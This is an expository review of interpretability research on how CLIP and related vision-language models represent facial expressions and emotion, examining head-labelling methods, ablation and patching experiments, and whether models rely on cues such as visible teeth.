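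ImageNet's categories are objects and animals, so this test can't rule out that an earlier layer adds information about expressions directly to the output. It also doesn't measure what earlier layers pass to later ones. An early layer may well recognise a smile and store the result in the patch vectors, and a late head may then copy it to the class token. That late "expression head" would be adding to the image vector an expression that an earlier layer had already recognised.

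### How TextSpan picks its labels

A head's contribution differs from image to image. TextSpan looks for the texts that best describe those differences. It needs a set of images, a pool of candidate texts, and the number of labels to produce, and it works as follows:

1. Run the images through the model and record the head's contribution to each.
2. Turn every candidate text into a vector with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part of the vector that lies in the space of the head's contributions.
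3. Take the dot product of each text with each contribution. The text whose dot products have the highest variance across the images becomes the label.
4. Remove the direction of that text from all the contributions and from all the other texts.
5. Go back to step 3 until the list is long enough.

This resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, except that every direction must come from a text in the pool.

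A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a head's contributions have only two dimensions. Once we subtract the average, its contributions to four images are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pool holds three texts.

| Text | Vector | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "smiling face" | (1, 0) | 2 | chosen in round 1 |
| "photo of a child" | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.46 | 0.18 |
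| "outdoor scene" | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The dot products with "smiling face" are 2, −2, 0 and 0, and their mean square is 2. Those with "photo of a child" are 1.6, −1.6, 0.6 and −0.6, and their mean square is 1.46. "Smiling face" is chosen first. Removing its direction leaves only the vertical component of each vector, so "photo of a child" shrinks to (0, 0.6) and "outdoor scene" is chosen second.

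If we delete "smiling face" from the pool and run the algorithm again, "photo of a child" comes first with 1.46, and "outdoor scene" again comes second. The head has not changed and still varies most with smiling, but none of its labels mentions a face.

Both lists also reconstruct the head perfectly, because any two different directions span a plane. In the study's main numerical check, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced every head's contribution with the part that its labels could express, and averaged away the MLPs and everything outside the last four layers. The model still got 72.77% on ImageNet with 60 labels per head. But a head in this model can only write in 64 independent directions, so 60 labels cover nearly all of them whatever the labels are about. The wording did make some difference, since the team's sentences beat both common English words and random vectors at every list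 length they tried, but the accuracy figure is still weak evidence for any single label.

Variance also doesn't reflect sign, so a head that pushes the image vector away from "smiling face" whenever someone smiles would get the same label as one that pushes towards it.

Step 4 may also put expressions at a particular disadvantage. If we add a fourth text, "scowling face", at (−0.8, 0.6), roughly the opposite of smiling, its variance in the first round is 1.46, nearly three times that of "outdoor scene". After the algorithm removes the smiling direction, the variance of "scowling face" falls to 0.18, below that of "outdoor scene". Because smiling and scowling lie at opposite ends of one axis, removing the direction of one removes most of the other's variance. Letters or countries presumably need many separate directions, so a head for letters can fill its list with letters. A head that tracked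 expressions along one strong axis could end up with one expression at the top of its list and unrelated texts below.

### The labels that mention expressions

Gandelsman and colleagues' main table presents nine selected heads, labelled geolocation, counting, letters, colours, animals, objects, textures, shapes and locations. None is labelled as an emotion head. The top five descriptions for the letters head, for example, are V, F, D, T and X.

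In the full lists, at least three of the 64 heads have a facial expression among their top five descriptions, and a fourth has a label about frustration. In the table below, L21.H10 means head 10 of layer 21, with both numbered from zero.

| Head | First three descriptions, in order |
|---|---|
| L21.H10 | "Playful winking facial expression"; "Joyful toddlers"; "Close-up of a textured plastic" |
| L21.H5 | "Inquisitive facial expression"; "Artwork featuring typographic patterns"; "A photograph of a big object" |
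| L20.H7 | "Energetic children"; "Grumpy facial expression"; "Intricate ceramic patterns" |
| L22.H15 | "Contemplative urban view"; "Photograph revealing frustration"; "Celebratory atmosphere" |

L21.H10 looks like the best candidate, because its top description is "Playful winking facial expression" and its second is also cheerful. Its five descriptions also include "An image of a Teacher" and "Image with a seven people" (the pool's wording). The toddlers, teachers and groups in the list suggest a head for people, perhaps for children and classrooms. The winking description may have ranked first because it was the best available description of a lively person in close-up. But the list also fits a head with one strong axis for expression and a lot of miscellaneous content, and we can't tell which is right from the labels alone.

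The other descriptions for L21.H5 share no theme that would support its first label. They cover typography, a big object, a reflective landscape and a burst of motion. Either the head has one direction for expression among unrelated ones, or "inquisitive" was the closest text to something that no description in the pool matched. In L20.H7 the expression comes second, so the label stands for what remains of "grumpy facial expression" after the algorithm removes its overlap with "energetic children". That remainder is hard to picture because a grumpy face and an energetic child differ in mood, age and movement.

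L22.H15 has the most consistent emotional theme of the four heads, but that theme is the atmosphere of a scene. A street can look contemplative, or a stadium celebratory, without a visible face. This head would therefore be a reasonable place to look for a scene's mood, but not for facial movements such as raised lip corners.

Gandelsman and colleagues checked their labels by retrieving the images for which a head's contribution best matched the label, and the images fit in the examples they show. This check has the same weakness as top-image galleries for neurons, because it omits the grumpy faces to which the head did not respond. Their other retrieval method, which takes one image and finds others for which the same head makes a similar contribution, would be more useful here. When they queried a counting head with a picture of two objects, they got more pictures of two objects. Querying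 L21.H10 with a photograph of a winking adult should retrieve other winking people if the head tracks the expression, and people with any expression if it doesn't.

### The images and texts behind the labels

TextSpan can only detect variation that its images contain. In the worked example, half the images varied in expression and half in setting. If only a share p vary in expression and the rest in setting, the variance is 4p for "smiling face" and 1 − p for "outdoor scene". Once p falls below one fifth, "outdoor scene" becomes the first label, even though the head responds to a smile as strongly as before. In a collection like ImageNet, where people mostly appear next to the object that the category names, clear differences in expression are probably much rarer than differences in object and setting. A collection of portraits could give the same heads different labels.

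The texts were also biased. The team asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, general descriptions that could apply to almost any image. The prompt gave six examples, including "A photo that presents anger", so emotion was in the pool from the start, and "Photograph revealing frustration" sounds like a variation on that example. After looking at the first results, the team asked for more sentences of the kinds they had found, such as more colours and more letters, which brought the pool to 3,498 sentences. This is a sensible way to describe a colour head precisely, but it adds vocabulary for properties that have already turned up and leaves other properties less likely to be found.

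Many of the sentences also combine several properties, although the prompt asked for one at a time. "Joyful toddlers" combines a mood with an age group, and "Playful winking facial expression" combines a mood, a movement of one eye and the presence of a face. When such a sentence is selected, any of its parts could be the reason. A fairer pool for testing facial expressions would contain plain sentences about each expression, age group and setting, so that "a toddler" and "a smiling adult" could be scored separately.

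A larger pool of sentences doesn't solve this by itself. The team also tried 28,767 sentences about the ImageNet categories, which gave higher accuracy with short lists and about the same accuracy with 60 labels. These sentences help with objects such as dogs and teapots but don't add words for faces.

Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible reasons why some heads have no clear role: the head may have no coherent property, the pool may lack the right description, or several heads may have a role only in combination. All three could apply to expressions. The third would be the hardest to detect with TextSpan, which analyzes each head separately.

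### Scoring how well a label fits

Later studies have changed how researchers label heads, and sometimes the unit they label. None of these studies' main examples is a head for facial expressions.

In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) tested how many heads can be labelled with a single property. They ran TextSpan on six CLIP models, had ChatGPT name the property that each head's descriptions shared, and counted by hand how many descriptions fitted the name. In the best model, a ViT-L trained on LAION-2B, the name fitted most of the descriptions (at least three) for 36 of the 64 heads, or 56%. In the worst, a smaller model, the figure was 14.5%.

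Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, turned this idea into the Concept Consistency Score. For a head h with five descriptions T₁ to T₅ and a concept label C,

CCS(h) = the number of descriptions Tᵢ that fit C

Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) judge each description, which counts only if all three agree. One of the researchers also judged 100 descriptions and agreed closely with the language models. Cohen's kappa was 0.81 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

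The examples with a full score of 5 are heads for people, animals and nature. Heads for materials, locations and letters score 3. Among those with a score of 0 or 1 is a "professions" head, whose descriptions include Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race, street fashion and a leg. ChatGPT had to give this head some name, and the low score is a useful warning not to take the name seriously. (Head numbers do not carry over between models. L23.H11 is a people head in this study's examples and a letters head in the ViT-L that Gandelsman and colleagues studied.)

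For L21.H10, the score would be higher for "people" than for "facial expression". "People" fits four of the head's five descriptions, while "facial expression" clearly fits one, or two if joyful toddlers count. "Facial expression" fits only one description for each of L21.H5 and L20.H7, so by this measure none of the three is an expression head.

However, the score counts all five descriptions equally, even though TextSpan puts the one that explains the most variance first and the fifth may explain very little. A head with a single strong expression axis would get a score of 1, the same as the professions head. Weighting each description by the variance it explains would score such a head more fairly.

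High-scoring heads do seem to matter more for recognising objects. Switching them off usually reduced accuracy more than switching off low-scoring heads, but on CIFAR-10, a simple object-recognition test, three of the six models lost more accuracy without their low-scoring heads. The difference was tiny for two of them, but the third fell from 82.8% to 75.4% without its low-scoring heads and only to 78.9% without its high-scoring ones. The comparison did not include an expression task, so it gives no reason to dismiss a low-scoring head that might matter for faces.

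### Labelling directions inside a head

If a head can write in 64 independent directions, one name for the whole head may be too coarse. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, label the directions separately and without running images through the head. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), starts from the head's fixed matrix W, which determines what information the head can move. It applies singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple parts:

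W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each part pairs an input direction uⱼ with an output direction vⱼ. When a patch vector contains uⱼ, the head adds vⱼ, scaled by σⱼ, to the class token. The last four layers of ViT-L have 64 heads with 64 parts each, or 4,096 parts in total.

A second algorithm then describes each output direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts. Starting from the direction, it adds one concept at a time, choosing the concept γ with the highest

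score(γ) = ⟨r, γ⟩ + λ · (average similarity of γ to the concepts already chosen)

Here r is the part of the direction that the chosen concepts don't yet explain. The second term favours concepts that belong together, and λ sets the weight of that term. The concepts come from ConceptNet, a general knowledge base with about 1.35 million entries, so the right word is much less likely to be missing than from a pool of 3,498 sentences.

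The results are more fine-grained than TextSpan's. Within one colour head, separate directions stand for red, purple and blue. On the Waterbirds test, Gentile and colleagues removed only the directions linked to backgrounds, leaving the rest of each head in place, and accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Accuracy was 68.0% when they instead removed the whole heads that TextSpan had linked to backgrounds.

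The ViT-L heads that the study shows in detail cover locations, objects and body parts, materials, people, colours and letters. The body-parts head has directions for ears, feet and "facial", but its descriptions are about parts of the body, not facial expressions. An emotion word appears in the people head, where the concept with the largest weight in one of the leading directions is "unhappy couples". The others in that direction are "tag team", "co founders", "tandem bicycles" and "couples together", so the common element is two people. On its own, "unhappy couples" would have suggested a direction for unhappiness, and "joyful toddlers" could mislead in the same way.

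This is still a small sample, because the detailed tables show only the five strongest directions in each of six ViT-L heads, or 30 of the 4,096. A direction for expressions could easily be among the rest. Gentile and colleagues found background directions by having a language model rate every direction's concept list from 1 to 5 for its connection with outdoor locations. Repeating that search for "facial expression" would cover all 4,096 directions and need no photographs of faces.

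Such a search would find directions in which a head can write, but not how often it does so. The head's actual contribution also depends on how well the patches match the input direction and on where the head attends, so it may hardly ever write in a direction with a large σ. Although Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free, it uses the average image embedding of the large CC12M collection to bring image and text vectors closer together before comparing them. That average is a much smaller source of bias than TextSpan's dependence on how images vary.

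The method is also least accurate in layers 20 and 21, which contain the three heads whose published lists include facial expressions. Its descriptions become more accurate and coherent towards the last layer. Gentile and colleagues suggest that this is because earlier layers contain simpler visual properties, which a dictionary of concepts matches poorly, and because the final matrix P suits the last layer's vectors better than those of earlier layers. If a direction in layer 21 stood specifically for "one eye closed", the method might still describe it badly using ConceptNet.

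### Combining neurons with heads

ResNet versions of CLIP, in which Goh and colleagues found the happy and grumpy neurons, need a different decomposition. Their layers apply a non-linear step after each addition, so the output is not a plain sum over layers. It is still a sum over the last step, where several attention heads pool the activations of the final convolutional layer into one vector. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* splits this step into pairs of one neuron n and one head h:

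contribution of (n, h) = (Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢₙ) · wₙₕ

In this formula, zᵢₙ is the neuron's activation at position i, αᵢ is the head's attention to that position, and wₙₕ is a fixed vector in the joint embedding space. The image affects only the number in brackets, so each neuron-head pair contributes a varying amount along a fixed direction. Describing each pair by a single direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, while describing each neuron by a single direction lowered it to 66.9%. The first result follows almost directly from the formula. The second is more informative because it means that one label can't describe a neuron's effect on the output, since the same activation pushes the image vector in different directions through different heads.

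Most neuron-head pairs matter little. Keeping a fixed 20% of them and replacing the rest with their averages reduced accuracy by about 5%. Some of the important pairs respond to a narrower range of images than their neuron does. For example, one neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its pair with head 21 responds most to butterflies on clothing.

A split of this kind would be interesting for the happiness neuron, which responds both to smiling faces and to the printed word "joy". If one head attended to faces and another to writing, the two responses might reach the output through different pairs, and a researcher could measure the response to faces separately. But a pair responds to every position its head attends to, so both responses could just as well go through the same pair.

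The text that best describes neuron 1300, one of the study's examples, is "smileys". Its next two texts are "masterpieces" and "affiliated", and the images with the largest contributions show people. Its pair with head 46 also contributes most to images of people, but the best text for the pair is "cnn". A researcher who searched only the text labels for words about smiling would have picked out this neuron, but looking at its images would have raised doubts about the label.

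## Does the model use these components when it judges emotion?

A neuron that responds to smiling faces, or a head whose label mentions winking, may have no effect on whether the model matches a photograph with "happy". The model could hold the information in one component and base its answer on another. A classifier trained on the activations can't show which components affect the answer, so researchers also change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

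### What classifiers recover from frozen CLIP

In *Emotion Recognition with CLIP and Sequential Learning*, Zhou, Ling and Cai (2025) compared CLIP's original image features with features they had retrained for faces. They used Aff-Wild2, a collection of about 600 videos labelled for eight expression categories (the six basic emotions, neutral and "other"), twelve action units, and valence and arousal.

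In their system, a CLIP encoder turns each video frame into a vector. A temporal convolutional network then combines the vectors of neighbouring frames, a small transformer relates frames across a segment of 300, and a final network makes the predictions. The "frozen" version kept the encoder's original weights, while for the fine-tuned version the team first retrained all of them on Aff-Wild2. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for expressions and action units. For valence and arousal, it gives a measure of agreement. A perfect score is 1 in every column.

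| Version | Expressions | Action units | Valence and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.230 | 0.390 | 0.220 |
| Frozen CLIP, both temporal stages | 0.412 | 0.527 | 0.505 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, no convolutional stage | 0.447 | 0.562 | 0.570 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, no transformer stage | 0.453 | 0.572 | 0.571 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, both temporal stages | 0.465 | 0.580 | 0.587 |

Frozen CLIP beats the baseline by a wide margin, so its features must contain a lot of information about faces. The action-unit score is the better evidence about facial configuration, because action-unit labels don't name emotions.

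Unlike a linear probe, though, the frozen version has temporal stages with their own weights, trained on the emotion labels, and these can use the surrounding frames to classify an ambiguous one. In the fine-tuned system, removing the convolutional network lowers the expression score by only 0.018, and removing the transformer lowers it by only 0.012. But the team removed only one stage at a time, so the remaining stage could have made up for much of the loss. They didn't report results for frozen CLIP without either stage, which would have shown how much a classifier can read from a single frame.

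Fine-tuning adds 0.053 to the expression score, but the exact gain is uncertain. All these figures come from one of five ways of splitting the data, and the full system's expression score ranged from 0.427 to 0.470 across the five. Retraining every weight can change what a neuron or head responds to, so the fine-tuned system's higher score is not evidence about the emotion neurons that Goh and colleagues found in the original model.

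### Changing a component and watching the answer

Let h be the vector that a component adds for a given image. The studies below replace h in one of four ways:

| Intervention | Replacement for h | What a change in the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-ablation | The average of h over many images | The answer depends on how the component varies between images |
| Amplification | αh, with α above 1 | More of the component's output shifts the answer |
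| Sign inversion | −h | Pushing in the opposite direction shifts the answer |
| Activation patching | The component's value for a different image | The component can carry a difference between the two images |

Mean-ablation keeps the average of h because later layers normally receive it. Setting h to zero would remove the average too, and that alone might change the model's answer.

Inverting the sign of a head's output is more drastic than removing the head, and can eliminate a word that the model would still have written with the head removed. Suppose a model is choosing the next word of a caption, and "smile" leads the next-best word by 5 points, with one head contributing 3 of them. If the head is removed, "smile" still leads by 2 and the model writes it. If the head's output is inverted, "smile" trails by 1 and the model writes the other word.

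Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in the property of interest, such as a smiling photograph and an edited version with a neutral face. The experimenter runs the model on the neutral version but copies in one component's activation from the smiling version. If F is the score for "happy" minus the score for "neutral", the normalised effect is

effect = (F_patched − F_neutral) / (F_smiling − F_neutral)

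If F is 4 for the smiling photograph, −2 for the neutral one and 1 after patching, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5, so this one component restores half the difference.

Patching and ablation can give different results for the same head. If two heads both pass on the information that a face is smiling, copying either one's output into the neutral run may restore much of the answer, but ablating either one may change very little because the other still passes the information on.

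A component can affect the answer directly, through what it adds to the final output, and indirectly, through later components that use its output. Suppose a head in layer 15 adds 1 point to an image's match with "a smiling face", and a head in layer 22 uses that head's signal to add another 3. Replacing only the first head's term in the final sum lowers the match by 1 point. Replacing the first head's output while the model is running lowers it by 4, because the later head no longer receives the signal.

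### Attention heads in CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation to study how CLIP recognises birds and objects, but not facial expressions. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, applied the method to photographs of people. They used 25,416 images of 42 occupations to test which attention heads make CLIP's prediction of a person's occupation depend on the person's gender or age. CLIP labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

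To find candidate heads, the team averaged each head's contribution over all images of an occupation and compared the average with text vectors for the occupation and for words such as "woman" or "elderly". A head became a candidate if its average clearly matched one demographic group and was also somewhat related to the occupation. Four heads met these criteria for gender, all in the last three layers. The team then replaced these heads' direct contributions with averages and measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when men and women in the same occupation get the same predictions and rises towards 1 as the predictions diverge.

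Ablating the four heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%. These changes are small, and ablating any four heads might have produced them, so the team also ablated ten random sets of four heads from the same layers. V stayed at 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and accuracy averaged 64.16%. Most of the effect on doctors came from a single head in the last layer. Ablating it alone raised the share of female doctors whom CLIP classified correctly from 13.4% to 26.3%.

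The same procedure picked three heads for age, but ablating them lowered V for age only from 0.224 to 0.222. For guards, the occupation with the largest age gap, ablation slightly increased the bias. From the ranking alone, the age heads would have looked about as convincing as the gender heads. Ablating a head with a label about facial expressions could likewise have little effect on how the model judges emotion.

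To select the heads, the team tried 2,400 combinations of two thresholds and kept the one that gave the lowest V without reducing accuracy, on the same images they used for the final result. They acknowledge the risk of circularity and cite the random heads as one safeguard. But the random heads did not go through a similar search, so the comparison favours the selected heads. Choosing the thresholds on one half of the images and testing on the other would remove this problem.

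One of the four gender heads is L21.H10, whose first TextSpan label was "Playful winking facial expression". Yasser and colleagues appear to have used the same ViT-L model as Gandelsman and colleagues, so this should be the same head. Ablating it alone lowered V for doctors from 0.399 to 0.356, which fits the suspicion that it is a head for people in general. Ablating a head for smiling could also lower V if the women in these photographs smile more often than the men. The study measured only predictions of occupation, so its results don't show which kind of head this is.

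A comparison with random heads is also necessary because removing a head does not always do harm. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, suppressed each of the 144 heads in a Chinese-language CLIP model in turn by cutting the weight it gives to image patches to a tenth and rescaling. They did this while the model was running, so the results include indirect effects. Suppressing one head in layer 11 raised average recall, a measure of how often the model finds the right image for a caption, from 79.9% to 81.1%. Suppressing all the heads that had done harm individually raised it to 82.5%. The gain was smaller on a separate set of test images, from 81.1% to 82.6%.

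The benefit of ablating heads depended on the type of image. When larger sets of heads, chosen by an optimisation procedure, were ablated, an English CLIP model ranked the right natural image first 77.4% of the time, up from 74.8%. On images of code, calculations and text for translation, the same ablation lowered its score from 17.1% to 14.6%. A head that seems harmful on photographs might therefore be useful for comics, and an ablation result for photographed faces may not apply to drawn ones.

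If ablating L21.H10 lowered CLIP's accuracy on happy faces by two percentage points, the drop would mean little by itself. The experimenter would also need to know how much ablating other heads in layer 21 changes that accuracy, and whether ablating L21.H10 lowers accuracy on angry faces or hair colour just as much.

*Don't Judge Before You CLIP* (Zalcher, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) uses LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to existing weights, to adapt a CLIP encoder to predict emotion. The resulting model, PerceptCLIP, has fewer than 3 million trainable parameters, but the matrices alter the attention layers, which determine what each head attends to and what it outputs. Ablating a head in PerceptCLIP would therefore test whether the adapted model uses that head, and the original CLIP may use it differently.

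Another difference is that PerceptCLIP predicts the emotion an image evokes in its viewers. One of its two emotion datasets, EmoSet, has 118,102 images in eight categories, including awe and contentment. A photograph of a mountain can evoke awe without showing a face, and a grinning murderer in a film can evoke fear. A head that matters for this task may have nothing to do with the emotion a person in the image seems to have.

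### Emotion words in captions

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) changed attention heads in generative models and counted the emotion words in the resulting captions. These heads belong to the language model that writes the caption, not to the image encoder. The target property, "sentiments", is a list of words such as "laugh", "smile", "sad" and "serious".

The method scores a head by how well the directions of these words can reconstruct its output. The directions come from the unembedding matrix, which the language model uses to turn its last internal vector into a score for every word or word fragment it could write next. The scoring works like this:

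1. Run a set of images through the model, record the head's output at the image patches, and average over the patches. This gives a matrix H with one row per image.
2. Keep only the rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to words on the list.
3. Choose the word whose direction overlaps most with the rows of H, adding up the absolute dot products over all images.
4. Reconstruct H as closely as possible from the words chosen so far, and subtract the reconstruction from H.
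5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on what is left, typically for 50 rounds.

The head's score is the share of the variance in H that the final reconstruction explains. TextSpan also picks texts one at a time, but it searches for the texts that best describe a head. In this method, the experimenter chooses the topic in advance and ranks all heads by how well they fit it.

Basile and colleagues then took the 8, 16 or 32 highest-ranking heads, multiplied their outputs by −1 to suppress the property or by 5 to amplify it, and had the model write one-sentence captions for photographs from Flickr30k. For comparison, they drew ten random sets of other heads, with the same number in each layer as the selected heads. The table shows the results for 8 heads, giving the number of sentiment words in the captions as a ratio to the unmodified model's number. The figures for random heads are medians.

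| Model | Selected heads × −1 | Random heads × −1 | Selected heads × 5 | Random heads × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.10 | 1.10 | 4.13 | 1.00 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.25 | 1.12 | 7.31 | 0.88 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.36 | 0.94 | 1.57 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.60 | 1.30 | 3.05 | 1.03 |

The selected heads influence these words in all four models. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, inverting 8 of about 1,000 heads removed 90% of the sentiment words, and inverting 32 removed 97%. Caption quality, measured by similarity to human captions, stayed at 97% or more of its original level after inversion, but amplification lowered it to 88–93%. A simpler method, which chose heads by how strongly their outputs favour the listed words on average, didn't suppress the words. With 8 heads chosen this way, the count rose to 1.23.

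The original captions probably contained few sentiment words. Every sentiment count reported for LLaVA-NeXT-13B is a multiple of 1/16 after rounding, which suggests that the unmodified model wrote only about 16 sentiment words in the whole test. The effects are still far larger than those of random heads, but the ratios are less reliable than their two decimal places imply.

In one example, the original caption was "A young woman with long brown hair and a smile". After the team inverted 16 sentiment heads, LLaVA-NeXT-7B wrote "Girl with long brown hair blowing in the wind". After they amplified the same heads, it mentioned a happy girl with a big smile. The inverted model may have failed to register the smile, or it may have registered it but left it out of the caption. The study reports only the captions, but asking "Is her mouth turned up at the corners?" could distinguish the two, because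 the answer doesn't need a sentiment word.

Given the design, at least part of the effect is probably on wording. The team chose heads whose outputs resembled the directions of emotion words, then measured the outcome by counting words from the same list. They scored the heads on image patches but changed them at every position, including where the model writes its caption. They suggest changing heads only at the image patches as future work. For Gemma3, they also had to restrict the list to words that the model stores as a single token, because otherwise the method would pick heads that specialise in writing individual letters.

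The experiment also doesn't separate faces from scenes. The model saw whole photographs, and "happy" could describe a wedding as easily as a face. The study doesn't report whether the sentiment heads affect colour words or counting, although it includes a similar check for image classification. Inverting 16 heads chosen for handwritten digits reduced accuracy on photographed house numbers to 43% of its original level, but left accuracy on two sets of aerial images at 90% and 105% of their original levels. A useful version for emotion would use words for happiness to choose the heads, then test them on angry faces, happy faces and happy scenes without faces.

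### From an edited face to an emotional story

Zhang and colleagues selected components by comparing images, not from a word list. They collected pictures of people, animals, anime characters and emojis that showed one clear emotion and no writing, and kept only those that the model classified with high confidence. They paired each picture with a version edited to look neutral. They used 250 pairs to calculate the directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear, and another 250 to trace the components.

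The model was given one of the two images and had to continue a neutral sentence "with emotion". After "I found a piece of paper in my pocket", for example, Qwen3-VL-4B wrote about relief and gratitude for the happy image and about loneliness for the sad one. Another language model extracted the emotion words from each continuation. The hit rate is how often these words match the target emotion after related words are grouped into the same category.

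The team searched layers first, then heads, then neurons. They added a small multiple of an emotion's direction at one layer at a time while the model looked at a neutral image. The effects were largest in layers 16 to 22 of 36 and peaked at layer 19, where the hit rate for anger rose by about 40%. They then patched individual heads in earlier layers, copying each head's activation from the run with the emotional image into the run with the neutral one. They measured how far the attention output at layer 19 moved towards the emotion's direction. This measure, a cosine similarity, replaces the difference between two word scores in the patching formula, since a story has no single correct next word. Finally, they used gradients to estimate which neurons fed the most influential heads.

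They also patched whole groups of positions. In layers 0 to 7, copying the image positions increased the hit rate most, by 15.0%. The largest increase came from the positions of the prompt's words in layers 8 to 18 (16.2%), and from the last position, where the model predicts the next word, in layer 19 and later (17.3%). The early result is unsurprising because replacing every image position at the start is almost the same as swapping the image. The later results suggest that the model moves emotional information into the text positions before it begins to write.

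Few of the heads that influenced layer 19 did so for all four emotions, though sadness, anger and fear shared some. The heads that influenced the last layer overlapped much more across emotions. This could mean that the model distinguishes emotions in its middle layers and later uses shared components to write emotional prose. For anger, masking the selected heads substantially reduced the hit rate, and restoring them recovered it. Doing the same with an equal number of random heads made almost no difference. These results appear in a graph without exact figures.

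The team then used the findings to develop VEENA, a method for improving the model. It doubles the weight that selected heads give to the image and multiplies the activations of selected neurons by 1.5. Across nine datasets, the average score rose from 58.1% to 64.8% for Qwen3-VL-4B. The gains were smaller for the 8-billion-parameter version (62.03% to 64.25%) and for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (55.94% to 59.62%).

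The random controls make the gains from amplifying heads look less specific to emotion. The next table combines results from two experiments, both presumably run on Qwen3-VL-4B, the study's main model. MER2023 tests basic emotions, CMU-MOSI tests positive versus negative sentiment, and OV-MERD+ tests open-ended emotion words. PAI is an earlier method that strengthens attention to the image without identifying emotion heads.

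| Change to the model | MER2023 | CMU-MOSI | OV-MERD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.92 | 51.65 | 40.42 |
| Amplify random heads | 56.35 | 53.77 | 41.93 |
| Amplify selected heads | 59.12 | 55.86 | 47.42 |
| PAI | 59.61 | 54.37 | 46.32 |
| Full VEENA (heads and neurons) | 66.03 | 54.97 | 49.67 |

Random heads produced about half of the selected heads' gain on MER2023 and CMU-MOSI, and about a fifth on OV-MERD+. PAI did about as well as the selected heads. Much of the benefit may therefore come from increasing the model's attention to the image, which would probably help with many visual questions. The selected heads still beat random ones on all three datasets, so the choice of heads matters. But the masking experiment on anger is better evidence that the model uses these heads for emotion.

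It is unclear how much of this concerns faces, because the editor changed facial expressions and other emotional cues together. To make an image neutral, it had to close the mouth, hide the teeth and smooth the brow, but also erase tears, speech bubbles and anime symbols and remove props such as party hats. The team checked whether the edits preserved identity, background and objects, and the models under study judged these unchanged in more than 96% of cases, but this check did not cover the emotional cues.

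In the nine test datasets, each image is the middle frame of a video clip, and the model is prompted to consider body movements, the environment and subtitles as well as facial expressions. VEENA also made the model's writing slightly more emotional on neutral images, raising the emotion rating of descriptions that were meant to be factual from 1.43 to 1.59 on a five-point scale. The model's accuracy at recognising that these images were neutral fell from 98.86% to 96.59%.

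## Do the responses follow the emotion or surface cues?

A component that changes a model's emotion answers may still be responding to something that merely accompanies the emotion, such as visible teeth. People in photographs usually show their teeth when they look happy and hide them when they look neutral. *Reading Smiles* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos et al., 2025) examined how much the emotion judgments of generative models vary with whether teeth are visible.

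### Visible teeth

The team took 3,500 faces from AffectNet, 500 for each of the six basic emotions and 500 neutral. One annotator marked whether each face showed teeth, with no category for partly visible teeth. Nobody repeated the marking, so the study has no measure of how reliable the labels are.

| Label | Faces showing teeth |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 76% |
| Fear | 66% |
| Disgust | 62% |
| Surprise | 55% |
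| Anger | 39% |
| Sadness | 29% |
| Neutral | 22% |

Visible teeth are only a weak clue to happiness in this collection. Happy faces make up 14% of all the images and 22% of those with visible teeth, while fearful faces make up 19% of those with visible teeth. Teeth would be a much better clue in an ordinary photo album, where happy faces greatly outnumber fearful ones.

Ten generative models then chose one of the seven labels for every face, as did ViT-FER, a classifier trained specifically on facial expressions. Tsangko and colleagues measured average recall, which is the share of each emotion's faces that a model labels correctly, averaged over the seven emotions. For the best model it was 0.56 on faces with visible teeth and 0.45 on faces without. ViT-FER went from 0.46 to 0.39, and nearly all the other models also did worse without teeth. (The study calls its best model GPT-4o, but its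 results table names the smaller GPT-4o-mini.)

Tsangko and colleagues conclude that the best model relies partly on a shortcut, treating visible teeth as a sign of smiling and smiling as a sign of happiness. The difference in recall is poor evidence for this. Among faces with visible teeth, a model that always answered "happiness" would get every happy face right and every other face wrong, so its average recall would be one seventh, or 0.14. The actual recall was 0.56, which suggests that expressions with visible teeth are easier to read, perhaps because they are more intense. For example, a snarl is easier to recognise as anger than a tightened lip.

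The experiment shows that accuracy varies with visible teeth, but it can't show that the teeth cause the variation because the team edited no images. The faces with and without visible teeth are different photographs, mostly of different people, and may also differ in intensity, head position or picture quality.

### What the model reported about its own judgments

Tsangko and colleagues also prompted the GPT model to give a structured description of the face, including whether the teeth were visible, how open the mouth and eyes were, and where the eyebrows were. The model then rated valence and arousal. A linear regression on these descriptions accounted for 72% of the variance in its valence ratings and 77% in its arousal ratings.

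Eyebrows had the largest effect on valence. On a scale from −1 to 1, raised eyebrows added 0.64 compared with the omitted category, presumably furrowed eyebrows. Visible teeth added only 0.08 to valence and 0.16 to arousal. The valence figure for teeth is hard to interpret alone, because a toothy grin usually also counts as an open mouth (−0.20) with fully open lips (+0.23), and the model may also report that teeth featured in its reasoning (+0.28). With the 0.08 for visible teeth, these effects add up to +0.39.

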